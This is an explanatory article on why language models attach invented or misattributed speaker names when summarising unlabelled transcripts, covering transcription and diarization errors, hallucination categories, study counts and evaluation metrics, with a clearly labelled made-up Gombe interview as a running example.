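# Why language models invent speaker names when they summarise

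## What an invented speaker name is, and how a recording becomes a summary

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write many summaries of meetings, interviews and podcasts. They usually work from a transcript, which often labels the speakers only as Speaker 1 and Speaker 2, or doesn't label them at all. The summary sometimes attributes the words to a named person anyway. That name is invented if it has no support in the source or in anything supplied with it. A reader who sees only the summary can't tell an invented name from one that was in the transcript.

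The following transcript is made up.

| Time | Voice | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 00:04 | Speaker 1 | How long were you at Gombe before the chimpanzees let you come close? |
| 00:09 | Speaker 2 | Months. And the first time I saw one strip a twig and fish for termites with it, I forgot to write anything down. |
| 00:19 | Speaker 1 | Maria found your notebooks from that year, so we can check. |

So is this summary of it, though a model could easily produce something similar:

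> Maria interviews Jane Goodall about her early days at Gombe. Goodall recalls that the chimpanzees kept their distance for months, and that she forgot to take notes when she first saw one fish for termites.

Gombe is a national park in Tanzania, made famous by Goodall's study of its chimpanzees. But her name isn't in the transcript, and many other people have watched chimpanzees at Gombe and could have said these lines. Maria's name is in the transcript, because Speaker 1 talks about her. The rest of the summary is accurate except for "her" and "she", which the model used because it had named Speaker 2 as Goodall. The transcript doesn't show whether Speaker 2 is a woman.

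### From recording to summary

Some names are lost before any software processes the sound. On a video call, the platform shows each participant's name on a tile and highlights the tile of whoever is talking. *Point of Order* (2025), a study using public Zoom recordings, notes that speech-recognition transcripts discard these cues. Its pipeline recovered them by taking one video frame per second, finding the highlighted tile by its colour and reading the name on it. A podcast's title and description often name the speakers too. If the Gombe interview had a web page introducing the guest, anyone who uploaded only the audio file would have left out the guest's name.

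Speech recognition then turns the sound into words, without identifying who said them. Its standard measure, the word error rate, is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, streamed scripted English messages from a single reader to eleven current systems. In a quiet room, the default rates ran from 6.9% to 13.6%. When the reader whispered, four systems left out more than a quarter of the words, and the other seven left out at most 3%. Missing words can do more harm to naming than garbled ones, because a transcript that omits "I'm Maria" gives no sign that anyone introduced herself.

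The word error rate also weights every word equally, so missing "Maria" counts no more than missing "the". Names do seem to account for a good share of the errors. In *OSynth*, Porada, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) generated 570 hours of synthetic meetings at simulated organisations, which gave them an exact answer key, and tested systems built on OpenAI and Google models on a sample. Names, numbers and technical terms made up roughly two thirds of the mismatches they extracted when the OpenAI system had only the audio. *Improving Speech Recognition of Named Entities in Classroom Speech with LLM Revision* (2025) gives a typical example from a lecture on animal behaviour, where two recognisers both wrote "lawrence" for Lorenz, while one wrote "zeitz" and the other "zaitz" for Seitz.

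Diarization splits the recording by voice. A common design detects speech, converts short windows of it into lists of numbers that describe the voice, and groups the windows whose numbers are close. Each group gets an anonymous label, such as "Speaker 1". *Benchmarking Diarization Models* (Lanzendörfer, Grötschla and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 196.6 hours of audio in five languages. It scored each by its diarization error rate, which combines speech the model missed, speech it detected where there was none, and speech it gave to the wrong voice. The best commercial model reached 11.2% and the best open one 13.3%. Most of the error was missed speech, typically about a third of a second clipped from the edge of a longer segment. These rates therefore overstate the problem for naming, because only speech given to the wrong voice moves one person's words to another.

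A system can have a low error rate and still miscount the speakers, because the rate weights speakers by how long they talk. In *Toward accurate speaker inventories for online speaker diarization*, Kwon, Heo and colleagues (2026) counted the speakers that live systems returned on a set of web videos with up to 28 people in them. Systems with a fixed maximum returned 44–46% too few. A system with no maximum, which adds a speaker whenever a voice sounds unfamiliar enough, had the lowest error rate of the existing systems but returned 63% too many. Their own tracker, which waits for several matching samples before it registers anyone, reduced the count error to 16%. In the Gombe interview, merging the two voices would attribute the interviewer's questions to the guest. Splitting the guest in two would create a Speaker 3 who does not exist, and a summary could then invent a name for that speaker.

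Software then has to join the words to the labels. *From Who Said What to Who They Are* (Chen, Ho and colleagues, 2025) describes a usual method, in which each word goes to the voice segment where it starts, and a word that starts outside every segment is labelled "Unknown". On the paper's recordings of home visits by nurses and therapists, this step alone raised the diarization error from 21.1% to 23.1%. In one visit, a patient moved relative to the microphone and was labelled as two speakers. A language model that was given the whole conversation merged the two. It also identified the remaining voices as a physical therapist and the patient's son, since a conversation often reveals speakers' roles even when it doesn't reveal their names.

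At this point the transcript shows which stretches share a voice, but not whose voice it is. Linking a label to a real person is a separate step called speaker identification, which many pipelines skip. One way to do it is to compare voices. In the fullest version of the *OSynth* set-up, a model receives a short sample of each colleague's voice, then a clip of the unknown speaker, and must choose exactly one name from the list. The instructions don't allow "none of these" as an answer, so a visitor whose voice is not on file would presumably be given a colleague's name.

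The other way is by text. In *Identifying Speakers in Dialogue Transcripts*, Nguyen, Dernoncourt and colleagues (2024) observe that a name spoken aloud often belongs to the previous, current or next speaker, as in "Hi John, this is Sarah". They trained a model on NPR and CNN interviews to pick one of those three, or none. When it gave a name it was right 80.3% of the time, but it named only half of the speakers. It could have named 71 of the 106 people in the test at most, because the others' names were never spoken, even though introducing people is part of the format of broadcast interviews. The test was also small, with only 19 transcripts. The rule of thumb can fail too, as in the Gombe transcript, where the current and previous speakers are both candidates for "Maria" and both are wrong.

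Newer pipelines use a general-purpose language model for this job and sometimes give it more information. *VieSpeaker* (2026), a project that builds a Vietnamese voice dataset from online videos, gives the model up to seven opening segments for each voice, along with the video's title, channel name and description, and asks for a name and the evidence for it. In this setup, a name from the description counts as supported because the model was given the description. In *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, Martin and Venugopal (2026) used a model to name the speakers at more than 25,000 Californian council meetings. Naming speakers is easier in this setting because members of the public almost always have to state their names before they speak.

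Errors from the earlier steps carry through into this one. *Weakly Supervised Training of Speaker Identification Models* (2018) cites a rule-based naming system for French broadcast news whose false identifications rose from 17% to 75% of the speaking time when automatic diarization and transcripts replaced manual ones. Diarization and transcription are much better now, so the figures are of historical interest, but this step still depends on them.

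Summarisation is the last step, and the model that does it normally receives only text. In one *OSynth* meeting, an employee called Darren promises to deliver some design work by Friday. The OpenAI system, given the audio but no staff list, assigned the task to "Ryan", although nobody in the meeting had that name. Its instructions for listing tasks were to use the speaker's name if someone had mentioned it and otherwise to write "Unassigned". The system wrote "Darren Okafor" when it was also given voice samples and company documents.

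### Kinds of naming error

Researchers use the word hallucination for content that the source does not support, and they usually divide it into two types. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) defines an intrinsic hallucination as one that misrepresents material from the source, and an extrinsic hallucination as one that adds material a reader could not infer from the source. One of its examples is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, then running for mayor of London. One model's summary included the name "Nigel Goldsmith", which is extrinsic because the article mentions no Nigel. Another included "former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which is intrinsic because the article mentions both Khan and the office, but the summary joined them wrongly.

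| Case | In the Gombe example | Place in the split |
|---|---|---|
| Invented name | Speaker 2 becomes "Jane Goodall", whom nobody mentions | Extrinsic |
| Misattribution | Speaker 1 becomes "Maria", whom Speaker 1 was talking about | Intrinsic |
| Misheard or misspelt name | The recogniser writes "Marina" for "Maria", and the summary repeats it | Neither, if the transcript is the source |
| Legitimate inference | Speaker 1 says "I'm Maria", and the summary calls Speaker 1 Maria | Not a hallucination |
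| True but unsupported name | Speaker 2 really is Goodall, but nothing supplied shows it | Extrinsic, though true |

Definitions of these terms vary a little, and the difference affects how misattributed names are classified. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) use "intrinsic" only for output that contradicts the source, and "extrinsic" for output that the source neither supports nor contradicts. Calling the interviewer Maria is an intrinsic error under either definition, since people seldom talk about themselves in the third person. But suppose a third voice had said "Thanks, Maria" without making clear who was being addressed. Nothing would then contradict a summary that called Speaker 1 Maria, so the error would be extrinsic for Ji and colleagues and intrinsic for Maynez and colleagues. The distinction matters somewhat in practice.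 When Martin and Venugopal compared their model's names with human labels, most of the completely different names appeared elsewhere in the same transcript, which makes them misattributions rather than inventions.

Whether a misheard name counts as invented depends on whether the source is the recording or the transcript. A summariser that copies "Marina" from its transcript has repeated the recogniser's error. The finished summary often doesn't show whether the recogniser or the summariser made the mistake. In one *OSynth* meeting, the system assigned Devon Ashby's task to "Bevan", and in another meeting two days later it labelled the same employee "Devin". Porada and colleagues describe both names as invented, but they sound so much like "Devon" that "misheard" seems at least as good a description. The same doubt applies to "Ryan" for Darren. The distinction matters because a better recogniser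 might fix "Bevan" but would not fix "Jane Goodall".

Whether a name can be fairly inferred is not always as clear as when a speaker says "I'm Maria." Martin and Venugopal's instructions allow the model to use only names that people state or that the transcript very clearly implies, for instance when a clerk calls the next speaker. If the transcript gives only the first name "Maria", the model must return that without adding a surname. If the Gombe interviewer had opened with "Jane, how long were you at Gombe?", calling Speaker 2 "Jane" would be a fair inference, but "Goodall" would still come from outside the transcript, however good the guess.

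Guesses of that sort are often correct, and researchers disagree about how much they matter. In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) describe a machine-written summary that says "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker" when the article says only "Mr Juncker". The added first name and title are true, but neither is in the article. The researchers checked 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in 800 summaries of BBC news. About 15.5% were unsupported but true, and 14.8% were unsupported and either false or impossible to confirm. A year earlier, Maynez and colleagues had found a much higher error rate, with over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations (content the article doesn't support) wrong. The two studies used different models and counted different units, which probably explains much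 of the gap. Both covered news summaries in general, and neither measured how models name speakers.

Both groups hold that true additions can improve a summary. This is reasonable for Juncker, because the article gives a surname and a setting, and the model completes them. An anonymous voice gives no part of a name, so the model can only guess from the topic. Even if the guess is right, readers of the summary cannot know that it was a guess. "Jane Goodall" is therefore an invented name even if Goodall was the guest.

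### How the model writes, and how it could leave a blank

A language model writes a summary one small piece at a time. The pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words. At each step the model takes all the text so far, which includes the transcript, the request and whatever it has already written, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually among the likeliest, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole name is therefore a product. Treating each word as one token for simplicity:

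P("Jane Goodall") = P("Jane", given the text so far) × P("Goodall", given the text so far and "Jane")

After "Maria interviews", the model could continue with several words, including "Jane", "a" and "an". Once it has written "Jane" in a passage about chimpanzees, "Goodall" is almost certain to come next. No step in this procedure looks the name up or checks it against the transcript. The transcript affects the summary only by changing how probable each next word is.

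Those probabilities come first from pretraining. Developers have the model predict each next token in a very large body of text and adjust its internal numbers whenever the prediction falls short. To predict well, the model has to learn a lot about the world, including which names go with which subjects. This learned knowledge is its model memory, as distinct from the text it is given. Maynez and colleagues saw a pretrained model draw on this memory when it correctly dated the London mayoral election to 2016, a year not mentioned in the article it was summarising.

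Cao and colleagues measured the two influences by estimating the probability of a name in a finished summary twice, first given only the rest of the summary and then given the source as well. They used models that fill a gap from the words on both sides, a task closely related to next-word prediction. They assumed that adding the source should hardly change the probability of a wrong name. The Gombe summary would be an awkward case because it already contains the words "Gombe" and "chimpanzees", which would make "Jane Goodall" likely even without the transcript.

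A model fresh from pretraining continues text and does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers change this with instruction tuning. They train the model to reproduce good answers to example requests, then have it produce its own answers, score them, and adjust the model so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. The tuned model still writes token by token, but with different probabilities. What it learns to do when a detail such as a speaker's name is missing depends on the examples and the scoring. Maynez and colleagues observe that the usual word-by-word training objective for summarisers does not necessarily reward keeping to the source, and that human-written example summaries often contain facts missing from the article.

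Grounding means keeping to what the source supports, where the source is everything the model received for the task. When Porada and colleagues had another model grade their summaries, they told it to accept a full name in place of a first name wherever the staff list supported the expansion. "Devon Ashby" can be a grounded name if the model received a roster (a list of the people known to be present), but it may be a guess otherwise.

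Abstention means declining to fill a gap. In a summary it can be as plain as "an unnamed speaker", or "not stated" in a form that asks for a name. Martin and Venugopal's model had the code "NA" for the purpose. It can also be partial, as when a summary gives "Maria" without a surname or uses a role that the conversation makes clear. A grounded summary of the Gombe recording might run:

> An interviewer asks an unnamed guest about early days at Gombe. The guest says the chimpanzees kept their distance for months, and admits forgetting to take notes when first seeing a chimpanzee fishing for termites. Someone called Maria has found the guest's notebooks from that year.

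## How often models name speakers the transcript does not identify

Direct counts of invented speaker names are scarce. The most useful one comes from the Californian council meetings, where Martin and Venugopal compared a sample of their model's names with those that human annotators found in the same transcripts. The model named 48% of the speakers for whom the annotators found no name. The true rate of invention is probably lower, because annotators sometimes overlook a name. The model was also filling in a form with one entry per voice rather than writing a summary.

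### The council-meeting count

For the check, two research assistants read a stratified random sample of 62 transcripts. They saw only the text, which identified speakers by labels such as "SPEAKER 01", and guessed each speaker's name and whether that person belonged to the city government. They labelled 1,300 speakers, 722 of them as part of the government. In some transcripts an assistant labelled only the 25 people who talked most, so the sample overrepresents frequent talkers, who are presumably easier to name.

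The model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, read each transcript whole. Its instructions were to give a "best guess" at every speaker's real name, to use only names that the transcript supports, to write "NA" for anyone it couldn't confidently identify, and not to invent names, with the "not" in capitals. Few people who ask for a summary forbid invented names this explicitly, although the words "best guess" may have slightly encouraged guessing.

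| | Model gave a name | Model gave no name | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators found a name | 960 | 74 | 1,034 |
| Annotators found no name | 128 | 138 | 266 |
| Total | 1,088 | 212 | 1,300 |

The annotators found no name for 266 speakers, and the model named 128 of them (48%). Of the 1,034 speakers whose names the annotators did find, the model left 74 blank (7%). The model left 212 speakers blank in total, but these included only about half of the speakers the annotators could not name.

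The same 128 names make up only 12% of all the names the model gave, because most people at a council meeting are named at some point. The annotators judged that only a fifth of the speakers went unnamed, compared with a third in the broadcast interviews that Nguyen and colleagues used. In a podcast where nobody says a name, every speaker is unnamed, so the 48% figure applies rather than the 12%.

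The 48% is an upper bound on invention for these speakers because the annotators could have missed a name that was in the transcript. Council transcripts can be very long (one that the researchers used for a different check ran to over 90 pages), and a clerk may read out a name some time before that person speaks. There is some evidence that the annotators missed names. In 85 of the cases where their name differed from the model's, they had written a single name, usually a surname, and the model had given a fuller one, such as "Orlando Rocha" for "Rocha". In 56 of the 85, the extra part was in the transcript word for word.

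A smaller problem is that the researchers counted ten labels as "no name" when the annotators had written more than one name for the same voice. Leaving these ten out of the 266 "no name" labels would put the rate between 46% and 50%, depending on how many of the ten the model had named.

The other 29 fuller names may also be partly invented, because the extra part did not appear in the transcript in the form the model gave. Sometimes the model may only have corrected the recogniser's spelling. But council members are public figures, so a model could also add a first name from memory, although the instructions ruled that out. The table counts these speakers as named by both sides, so the 128 excludes any partly invented names among them.

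Thirty-six of the 128 names are single words, such as a first name alone. The instructions asked the model to give a partial name when the transcript contains only part of one, so many of these probably have some basis in the text, even if the model attached them to the wrong voice. Martin and Venugopal make the narrower point that their software would not link a single-word name to a voter record, so these names could not distort their statistics on who attends meetings.

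The remaining 92 are full names, and 22 of them (24%) matched a local voter record, compared with about 70% of public speakers across the whole dataset. This gap is weak evidence that models made names up. Real speakers may not match because city staff and consultants may live elsewhere, some residents aren't registered, and speech recognition gets some surnames wrong. An invented name can also match if it is common enough to belong to some voter in most cities.

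Before looking up a name, the matching procedure checks whether the name occurs in the transcript and drops it if it does not. Assuming the validation used the same procedure, at least part of each of the 22 matched names had to be in the transcript, so they are among the names least likely to be inventions. The 70 unmatched names would include any that the check removed. Martin and Venugopal do not report how many names it removed. That number would be the best available estimate of how many the model made up.

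Even that estimate would miss some guessed names. The check requires a first name and a surname to appear in the transcript, but not necessarily together, so it would pass a name that combines one person's first name with another's surname. It would also pass "Maria" as the name of the Gombe interviewer. If that interviewer had called the guest "Jane", the check would shorten "Jane Goodall" to "Jane G." and keep an initial that the model guessed.

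The paper's appendix lists 22 voter-record matches among the names that only the model gave, which is 17% of all 128 such names and 24% of the 92 full names. The main text gives a more reassuring figure of fewer than 2%. The researchers probably divided by the wrong total, since 22 is 1.7% of the 1,300 labelled speakers. Their broader reassurance still seems fair for their purpose, because 22 doubtful matches among 1,300 speakers would hardly change an average age. But someone reading a summary has no reason to care whether a wrong name also belongs to a registered voter.

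Martin and Venugopal also highlight 74% agreement on surnames, but this figure concerns a different error. It measures how often the annotators and the model chose the same surname for the 960 speakers that both named. For 125 of these speakers, the two names were completely different. For example, the annotators wrote "Barry Gilbert" where the model wrote "Jordan Brandman". Because 86% of the model's names for those 125 speakers appeared elsewhere in the transcript, Martin and Venugopal conclude that the model's errors are mostly misattributions rather than fabrications.

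That conclusion is reasonable for the 960, but it leaves out the 128, so it doesn't settle the overall balance between the two errors. The 86% comes to roughly 107 likely misattributions. The published counts don't show whether most of the 128 were inventions, which would make the two errors about equally common, or names that the annotators missed, which would make misattribution much more common.

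For a separate sample of meetings, the researchers listed the different names that the model and the annotators found. They ignored which voice each name belonged to, so swapping two speakers' names would not affect the result. Of the model's 213 surnames, 48 (23%) had no counterpart on the annotators' lists. As far as the annotators could tell, nobody with those names spoke. Some of the names may be invented, while others are presumably badly misheard, or belong to people like Maria who were only mentioned, or to speakers the annotators missed.

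These rates could be higher or lower in a summary. A form requires an entry for every speaker, whereas a summary can report that several residents objected without identifying them. But an ordinary request for a summary doesn't forbid invented names. The count also comes from one model and one kind of meeting, with unusually formal introductions.

### Speaker errors in summaries

Researchers who count errors in summaries rarely give invented speaker names their own category. Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) come fairly close in *DIAL-SUMMER*. They had Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, summarise 192 conversations between a person and an AI assistant, each 4 to 20 turns long. Human annotators then checked each summary for ten types of error.

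Two of the ten concern who the speakers are. "Speaker misattribution" means that the summary swaps the speakers or refers to the wrong one. In the researchers' example, the human calls a recipe "very yummy" and the summary attributes this opinion to the assistant. "Speaker identity bias" means that the summary assumes something about a speaker, such as gender or race. The "she" in the invented Gombe summary would count, and "Jane Goodall" presumably would too.

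None of the 192 summaries contained an assumed identity. Ramnath and colleagues attribute this to the transcripts' generic labels, "Human" and "Assistant", and to the quality of the summariser. Their prompt probably helped too. In it, they told the model to write about "the human user and the LLM assistant" and included two example summaries that did so. The model therefore always had an acceptable word for each speaker. The researchers report that they did see assumed identities in a preliminary look at SAMSum, a collection of realistic dialogues written by language experts. This result is therefore weak evidence about podcasts or interviews, where readers expect names and the topic may suggest one.

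In 24% of the summaries, the model put the turns in the wrong order or swapped the speakers, so swaps alone affected at most that share. Attribution should have been easy here, with only two clearly labelled speakers. Swaps tended to occur in the middle of a summary, and unsupported material at the end, where the model often added a remark about what a speaker had meant.

*Summaries, Highlights, and Action Items* (Asthana, Hilleli and colleagues, 2025) reports a related error. Seven Microsoft employees tried a recap tool on their own meetings, and four found their names paired with the wrong pronoun. The error was more common with non-Western names. The tool had the right name and guessed the gender, whereas the Gombe summary guesses a name and takes the gender from that. Seven people are too few to estimate a rate, and the tool's models are small and old by current standards.

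In most earlier error studies, an invented speaker name doesn't clearly belong to any one category. For *What's under the hood*, Kirstein, Wahle and colleagues (2024) had annotators check summaries by each of five models of 35 meetings from QMSum, a collection of business, academic and parliamentary meetings. An invented speaker name fits two of their error categories. "Wrong references" covers statements credited to the wrong participant and participants the summary wrongly left out, while "hallucination" covers incorrect names, dates and places.

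The rates varied widely by model. GPT-3.5 made wrong references in 9% of its summaries and hallucinated in 14%. For Pegasus-X, a specialised summariser, the figures were 40% and 37%. All of these models are long out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The same table for current models still wouldn't show how many of the errors were invented names.

A follow-up paper, *What's Wrong?* (Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp, 2025), introduced QMSum Mistake, a set of 200 annotated summaries by similarly old models. Its "coreference" category combines misattributed statements, references the model failed to resolve and people it left out. Annotators found such errors in 153 of the 200 summaries, and hallucinations in 143. The researchers built the set from 169 summaries with errors and 31 without, to test error detection, so these figures are not rates for ordinary use.

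*TofuEval* (2024) covers summaries of dialogues about a chosen topic. It separates "extrinsic information", which is new material that cannot be verified from the source, from "misreferencing", where a sentence refers to the wrong person or thing. The name "Jane Goodall" should count as extrinsic information, but the definition makes an exception for everyday common sense. An annotator who thinks everybody knows who studied the chimpanzees at Gombe might therefore accept the name.

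Some of the dialogues in *TofuEval* come from MediaSum, the collection of NPR and CNN interviews that Nguyen and colleagues also used. MediaSum transcripts give each speaker's name, and often a title and employer. A summariser given those labels can still credit words to the wrong person, but it should rarely invent a name. Error rates on such transcripts are therefore weak evidence of what happens when the labels are missing.

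Nguyen and colleagues did replace the speaker labels with "speaker1", "speaker2" and so on, but their system chose only among names that occurred in the text, so it could misattribute a name but not invent one. They also assumed that no text-based system could recover a full name such as Alisyn Camerota's from an interview in which people only say "Alisyn", which was reasonable for the system they had in mind. A current language model might well supply "Camerota" from memory. Names supplied this way would often be right, but some could be invented.

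The same limit applies to the older French broadcast system described in *Weakly Supervised Training of Speaker Identification Models*. It used the phrases around a name in the transcript, such as a thank-you, to decide which speaker the name belonged to, and it had no stored knowledge from which to invent a name.

### Why common scores miss the error

Most automatic scores compare a summary with a reference summary, usually one that a person wrote. The best-known, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases that the two have in common. Take the grounded Gombe summary from the previous section as the reference, and change only "an unnamed guest" to "Jane Goodall". The reference has 46 words, the altered version has 45, and they share 43. The single-word version of ROUGE is then

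2 × 43 / (46 + 45) = 94.5%

Changing "an unnamed guest" to "somebody" instead would give a score of 95.6%. A harmless edit and an invented name lower the score by almost the same amount, because both count as a few unmatched words.

Inventing a name can even raise a summary's score. Suppose the reference is the podcast's own description, which names Jane Goodall because its writers knew who the guest was. A summary that guessed her name would match more words than one that said "an unnamed guest". This is probably not unusual, since human-written summaries often include facts that the source lacks, as Maynez and colleagues noted of news.

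There is some evidence that scores behave this way in practice. Kirstein and colleagues (2024) compared automatic scores with annotators' judgements of 35 summaries by one model. ROUGE had almost no correlation with the presence of wrong references (−0.07 to 0.07). Two other scores tended to rise as hallucinations became more serious. BLEU, which also counts shared phrases, had a correlation of 0.35 with severity. QuestEval, which writes questions about one text and checks whether the other answers them, had a correlation of 0.34. This is surprising because QuestEval is meant to test factual accuracy.

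The correlations are also fragile, because only nine of the 35 summaries contained a hallucination and only four contained a wrong reference. The researchers calculated 80 correlations between scores and error severity, and about four of those would pass the usual significance test by chance. The ROUGE arithmetic above is a better reason than the correlations to distrust these scores for names, though both support the same conclusion.

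A more direct approach is to extract the names from a summary and look for them in the source. *CHI* (2026), a composite index of hallucination, includes a measure of this type:

unsupported share = (names in the summary − those also in the source or the reference) / names in the summary

"Names" here includes places and organisations. The invented Gombe summary contains "Maria", "Jane Goodall", "Gombe" and "Goodall", which the software would count as four names because it merges only exact matches and acronyms. If the grounded summary is the reference, it supports "Maria" and "Gombe" but not "Jane Goodall" or "Goodall", so 50% of the names are unsupported.

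This catches Goodall but misses the misattribution of the interviewer's words to Maria, because Maria's name is in the transcript. A name in the reference also counts as support, so a reference that mentioned "Jane Goodall" would halve the measured error to 25%, even though the model had seen no more evidence. For invented speaker names, checking only against the source and anything else the model received would be better. Someone would still have to separate speakers from people the conversation only mentions, and misspellings from inventions.

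Tests that ask directly for a speaker's name can hide the error in another way. *MP-Bench* (2026) has voice assistants listen to a group conversation and answer questions such as which speaker has a warm voice. A second model, instructed to ignore hedging and refusals, then extracts any valid name from the answer, even one that follows a statement like "I can't identify speakers". This makes sense for measuring whether the assistant can tell voices apart, but an assistant that says it doesn't know and then offers a tentative "Karen" gets the same result as one that states "Karen" as a fact.

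The list of valid names is also fixed at twelve. A reply that named anyone else would apparently count as containing no name, just like a refusal. The most serious kind of invention would then look the same as abstention in the results.

Language models can also check whole summaries for errors. They do better than counting words, but are not yet reliable enough to give a trustworthy error rate. Ramnath and colleagues tested how well several models detect speaker misattribution. GPT-5 reached 71% balanced accuracy and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 73%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty summaries a model flags and the share of sound ones it passes, so guessing gives 50%. Newer models may well do better.

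If a judge is right 72% of the time on both faulty and sound summaries, and 10 summaries in 100 have the error, it would flag about 7 of those 10 and about 25 of the 90 sound ones. Counting every flag as an error would give a rate of 32% instead of 10%, and most of the flagged summaries would be fine.

Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp got 90% for GPT-4 Turbo on their broad coreference category. They used a separate copy of the model for each type of error and asked it to reason step by step. Newer judges scored much lower on *DIAL-SUMMER*. The most likely reason is that the errors in Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp's dataset were easier to spot, since the older summarisers in it tended to make severe coreference mistakes. The same set-up scored only 72% on hallucination, the category that explicitly covers content that isn't in the transcript. The judge sometimes confused hallucinations with omissions or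 coreference errors.

*OSynth* gave its judge the correct transcript, a reference summary and the roster, which should make it much easier to notice a name that nobody at the meeting had. Outside a synthetic benchmark, this material often doesn't exist.

Researchers could probably get a more reliable count, though, by taking interviews with known speakers, removing the labels and every spoken mention of the speakers' names, and asking a model for a summary. Any name the model then gave a speaker would be either invented or misattributed, and there would be no supporting line in the transcript for an annotator to overlook. But cutting names out of a conversation leaves odd gaps, which might make a model less likely to name speakers than it would be with an ordinary recording where nobody said a name.

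## How a model settles on a particular name

A podcast summary often opens with "In this episode," and then introduces the people talking. When the transcript doesn't identify them, the model may use a generic label such as "an interviewer", a name spoken in the recording, the name of a person it associates with the subject, or a default name of the sort it gives to characters it makes up. The table shows how likely each option might be for the Gombe interview. The percentages are illustrative, not measurements, and each word counts as one token.

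| Next word | Where it leads | After "In this episode," | After "In this episode, Maria interviews" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "an" | "an interviewer", "an unnamed guest" | 15% | 18% |
| "a" | "a journalist", "a researcher" | 10% | 27% |
| "the" | "the host", "the scientist" | 25% | 5% |
| "Maria" | A name from the transcript | 30% | 0% |
| "Jane" | A person associated with the subject | 12% | 40% |
| "Sarah" | A default name | 1% | 2% |
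| Anything else | | 7% | 8% |

Generic wording has half of the probability in both columns, but that half is split among three words, so the most likely single word is a name each time. Software that always picks the most likely word would write "In this episode, Maria interviews Jane Goodall". Software that picks words at random, in proportion to their probabilities, would continue with "Jane" in 40% of the summaries that begin "In this episode, Maria interviews". The same transcript could then produce an invented name on one run and "a researcher" on the next.

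The second column also depends on the first. Once the summary has named an interviewer, readers expect a named guest, so a misattribution can make an invention more likely. If the summary had begun "An interviewer talks to", the model would probably have given the guest a generic label. Grammar also affects the choice, since "Maria interviews a primatologist" can be followed by the topic of the interview, but "Maria interviews primatologist", without the article, needs a name next. Instruction tuning shifts all these probabilities, often away from the generic label, for reasons the next section explains.

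### Names spoken in the recording

People in conversation mostly say other people's names. *Speaker Naming in Movies* (2018), which describes a system for labelling film characters, sorts spoken names into three uses: introducing oneself ("I'm Sheldon"), addressing someone present ("Oh, hi, Penny") and talking about someone else ("So how did it go with Leslie?"). In the third case, the system lowers the probability that the person named is one of the nearby speakers. By that rule, "Maria found your notebooks" is evidence against calling Speaker 1 Maria. A general-purpose language model has no such rule built in. It has to learn the pattern from examples, and a name already in the transcript is easy to copy.

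*DiarizationLM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a conversation between two people in a car park. Speaker 1 says "Good morning Patrick, how are you?" and Speaker 2 replies "Good, good. How are you Tom?" A program that gave each speaker the name in their own line would get both wrong. Given this conversation and the video's title, "Tom meets Patrick in the parking lot", Google's chatbot Bard labelled both speakers correctly.

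Bard's reply gave the title as its reason, but the title doesn't show which voice is Tom's. The names in the title happen to be in the order in which the two speak, so the example can't show whether Bard used the greetings or just the order. Wang and colleagues had no suitable data for testing this ability and didn't measure how often it works. Their paper is mainly about correcting diarization errors, and it shows the same conversation with a few words on the wrong side of each change of speaker. If the first change had been marked two words earlier, Patrick's own turn would have begun with "Patrick".

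Anonymous labels help a model work out who is addressing whom. *MP-Bench* includes only conversations in which a language model could name every speaker when each turn had a label such as "Speaker 1", but not when it saw the words alone. Both versions contained the same names, so a model can fail to identify a speaker in an unlabelled transcript even when somebody says that speaker's name.

Advertisements are another source of names in podcasts. Litterer, Jurgens and Card (2024), in *Mapping the Podcast Ecosystem with the Structured Podcast Research Corpus*, collected transcripts of 1.1 million episodes from May and June 2020. They trained a classifier to decide whether each full name in an episode's description or opening words belonged to a host, a guest or neither. It was right 88% of the time on a held-out test. It mistakenly marked the actor Ryan Reynolds as a host because he appears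 in a common podcast advertisement, where he presumably talks much as a host would.

Annotators labelled 2,000 names to train the classifier, and 503 belonged to neither a host nor a guest. Litterer and colleagues also note that some hosts give only a first name or never introduce themselves. A model summarising such an episode might have a full name from the advertisement but none for the host.

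The researchers then linked each host's name to the first voice that said it. This works when hosts introduce themselves, but in the car-park conversation it would label Tom as Patrick. All these errors are misattributions, since the classifier chose only among names in the text.

### Names that speech recognition changes or adds

Some wrong names are already in the transcript when the summariser receives it. Language Log's *Name-transcription slop* (2025) compares YouTube's automatic transcript of the credits of *On the Media*, an American radio programme, with the names on the show's website. The transcript got two names right and six wrong, including "Broo Gladstone" for Brooke Gladstone and "Michael Owinger" for Micah Loewinger. "Michael Owinger" is probably the worse error for a summary, because it looks like an ordinary name and readers have no reason to doubt it.

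A language model might well correct "Broo" from memory, but the same process could turn a little-known person's name into a similar famous one.

Speech recognisers can also add names that nobody spoke. Dolev, Lutz and Aepli (2024), in *Does Whisper Understand Swiss German?*, ran OpenAI's Whisper on 16 short recordings of mock clinical interviews. Four of the transcripts contained a sentence that nobody had said. One was a closing line, "Subtitles by" in German, followed by a real person's name. The researchers attribute this line to subtitles in Whisper's training data.

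A summariser given only the text has no way to detect that such a line wasn't in the recording, and it could treat the subtitler as one of the speakers. Sixteen recordings are too few to give a reliable rate, and newer recognisers may insert such lines less often.

### Names that the subject suggests

In the Gombe interview, the name "Jane Goodall" can only come from the model's memory. Gombe, chimpanzees and termite fishing all point to her, though such details would point less strongly to a less famous researcher. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ramprasad, Ferracane and Lipton, 2024) calls this kind of conclusion a circumstantial inference, which is one that the conversation makes plausible but contains no direct evidence for.

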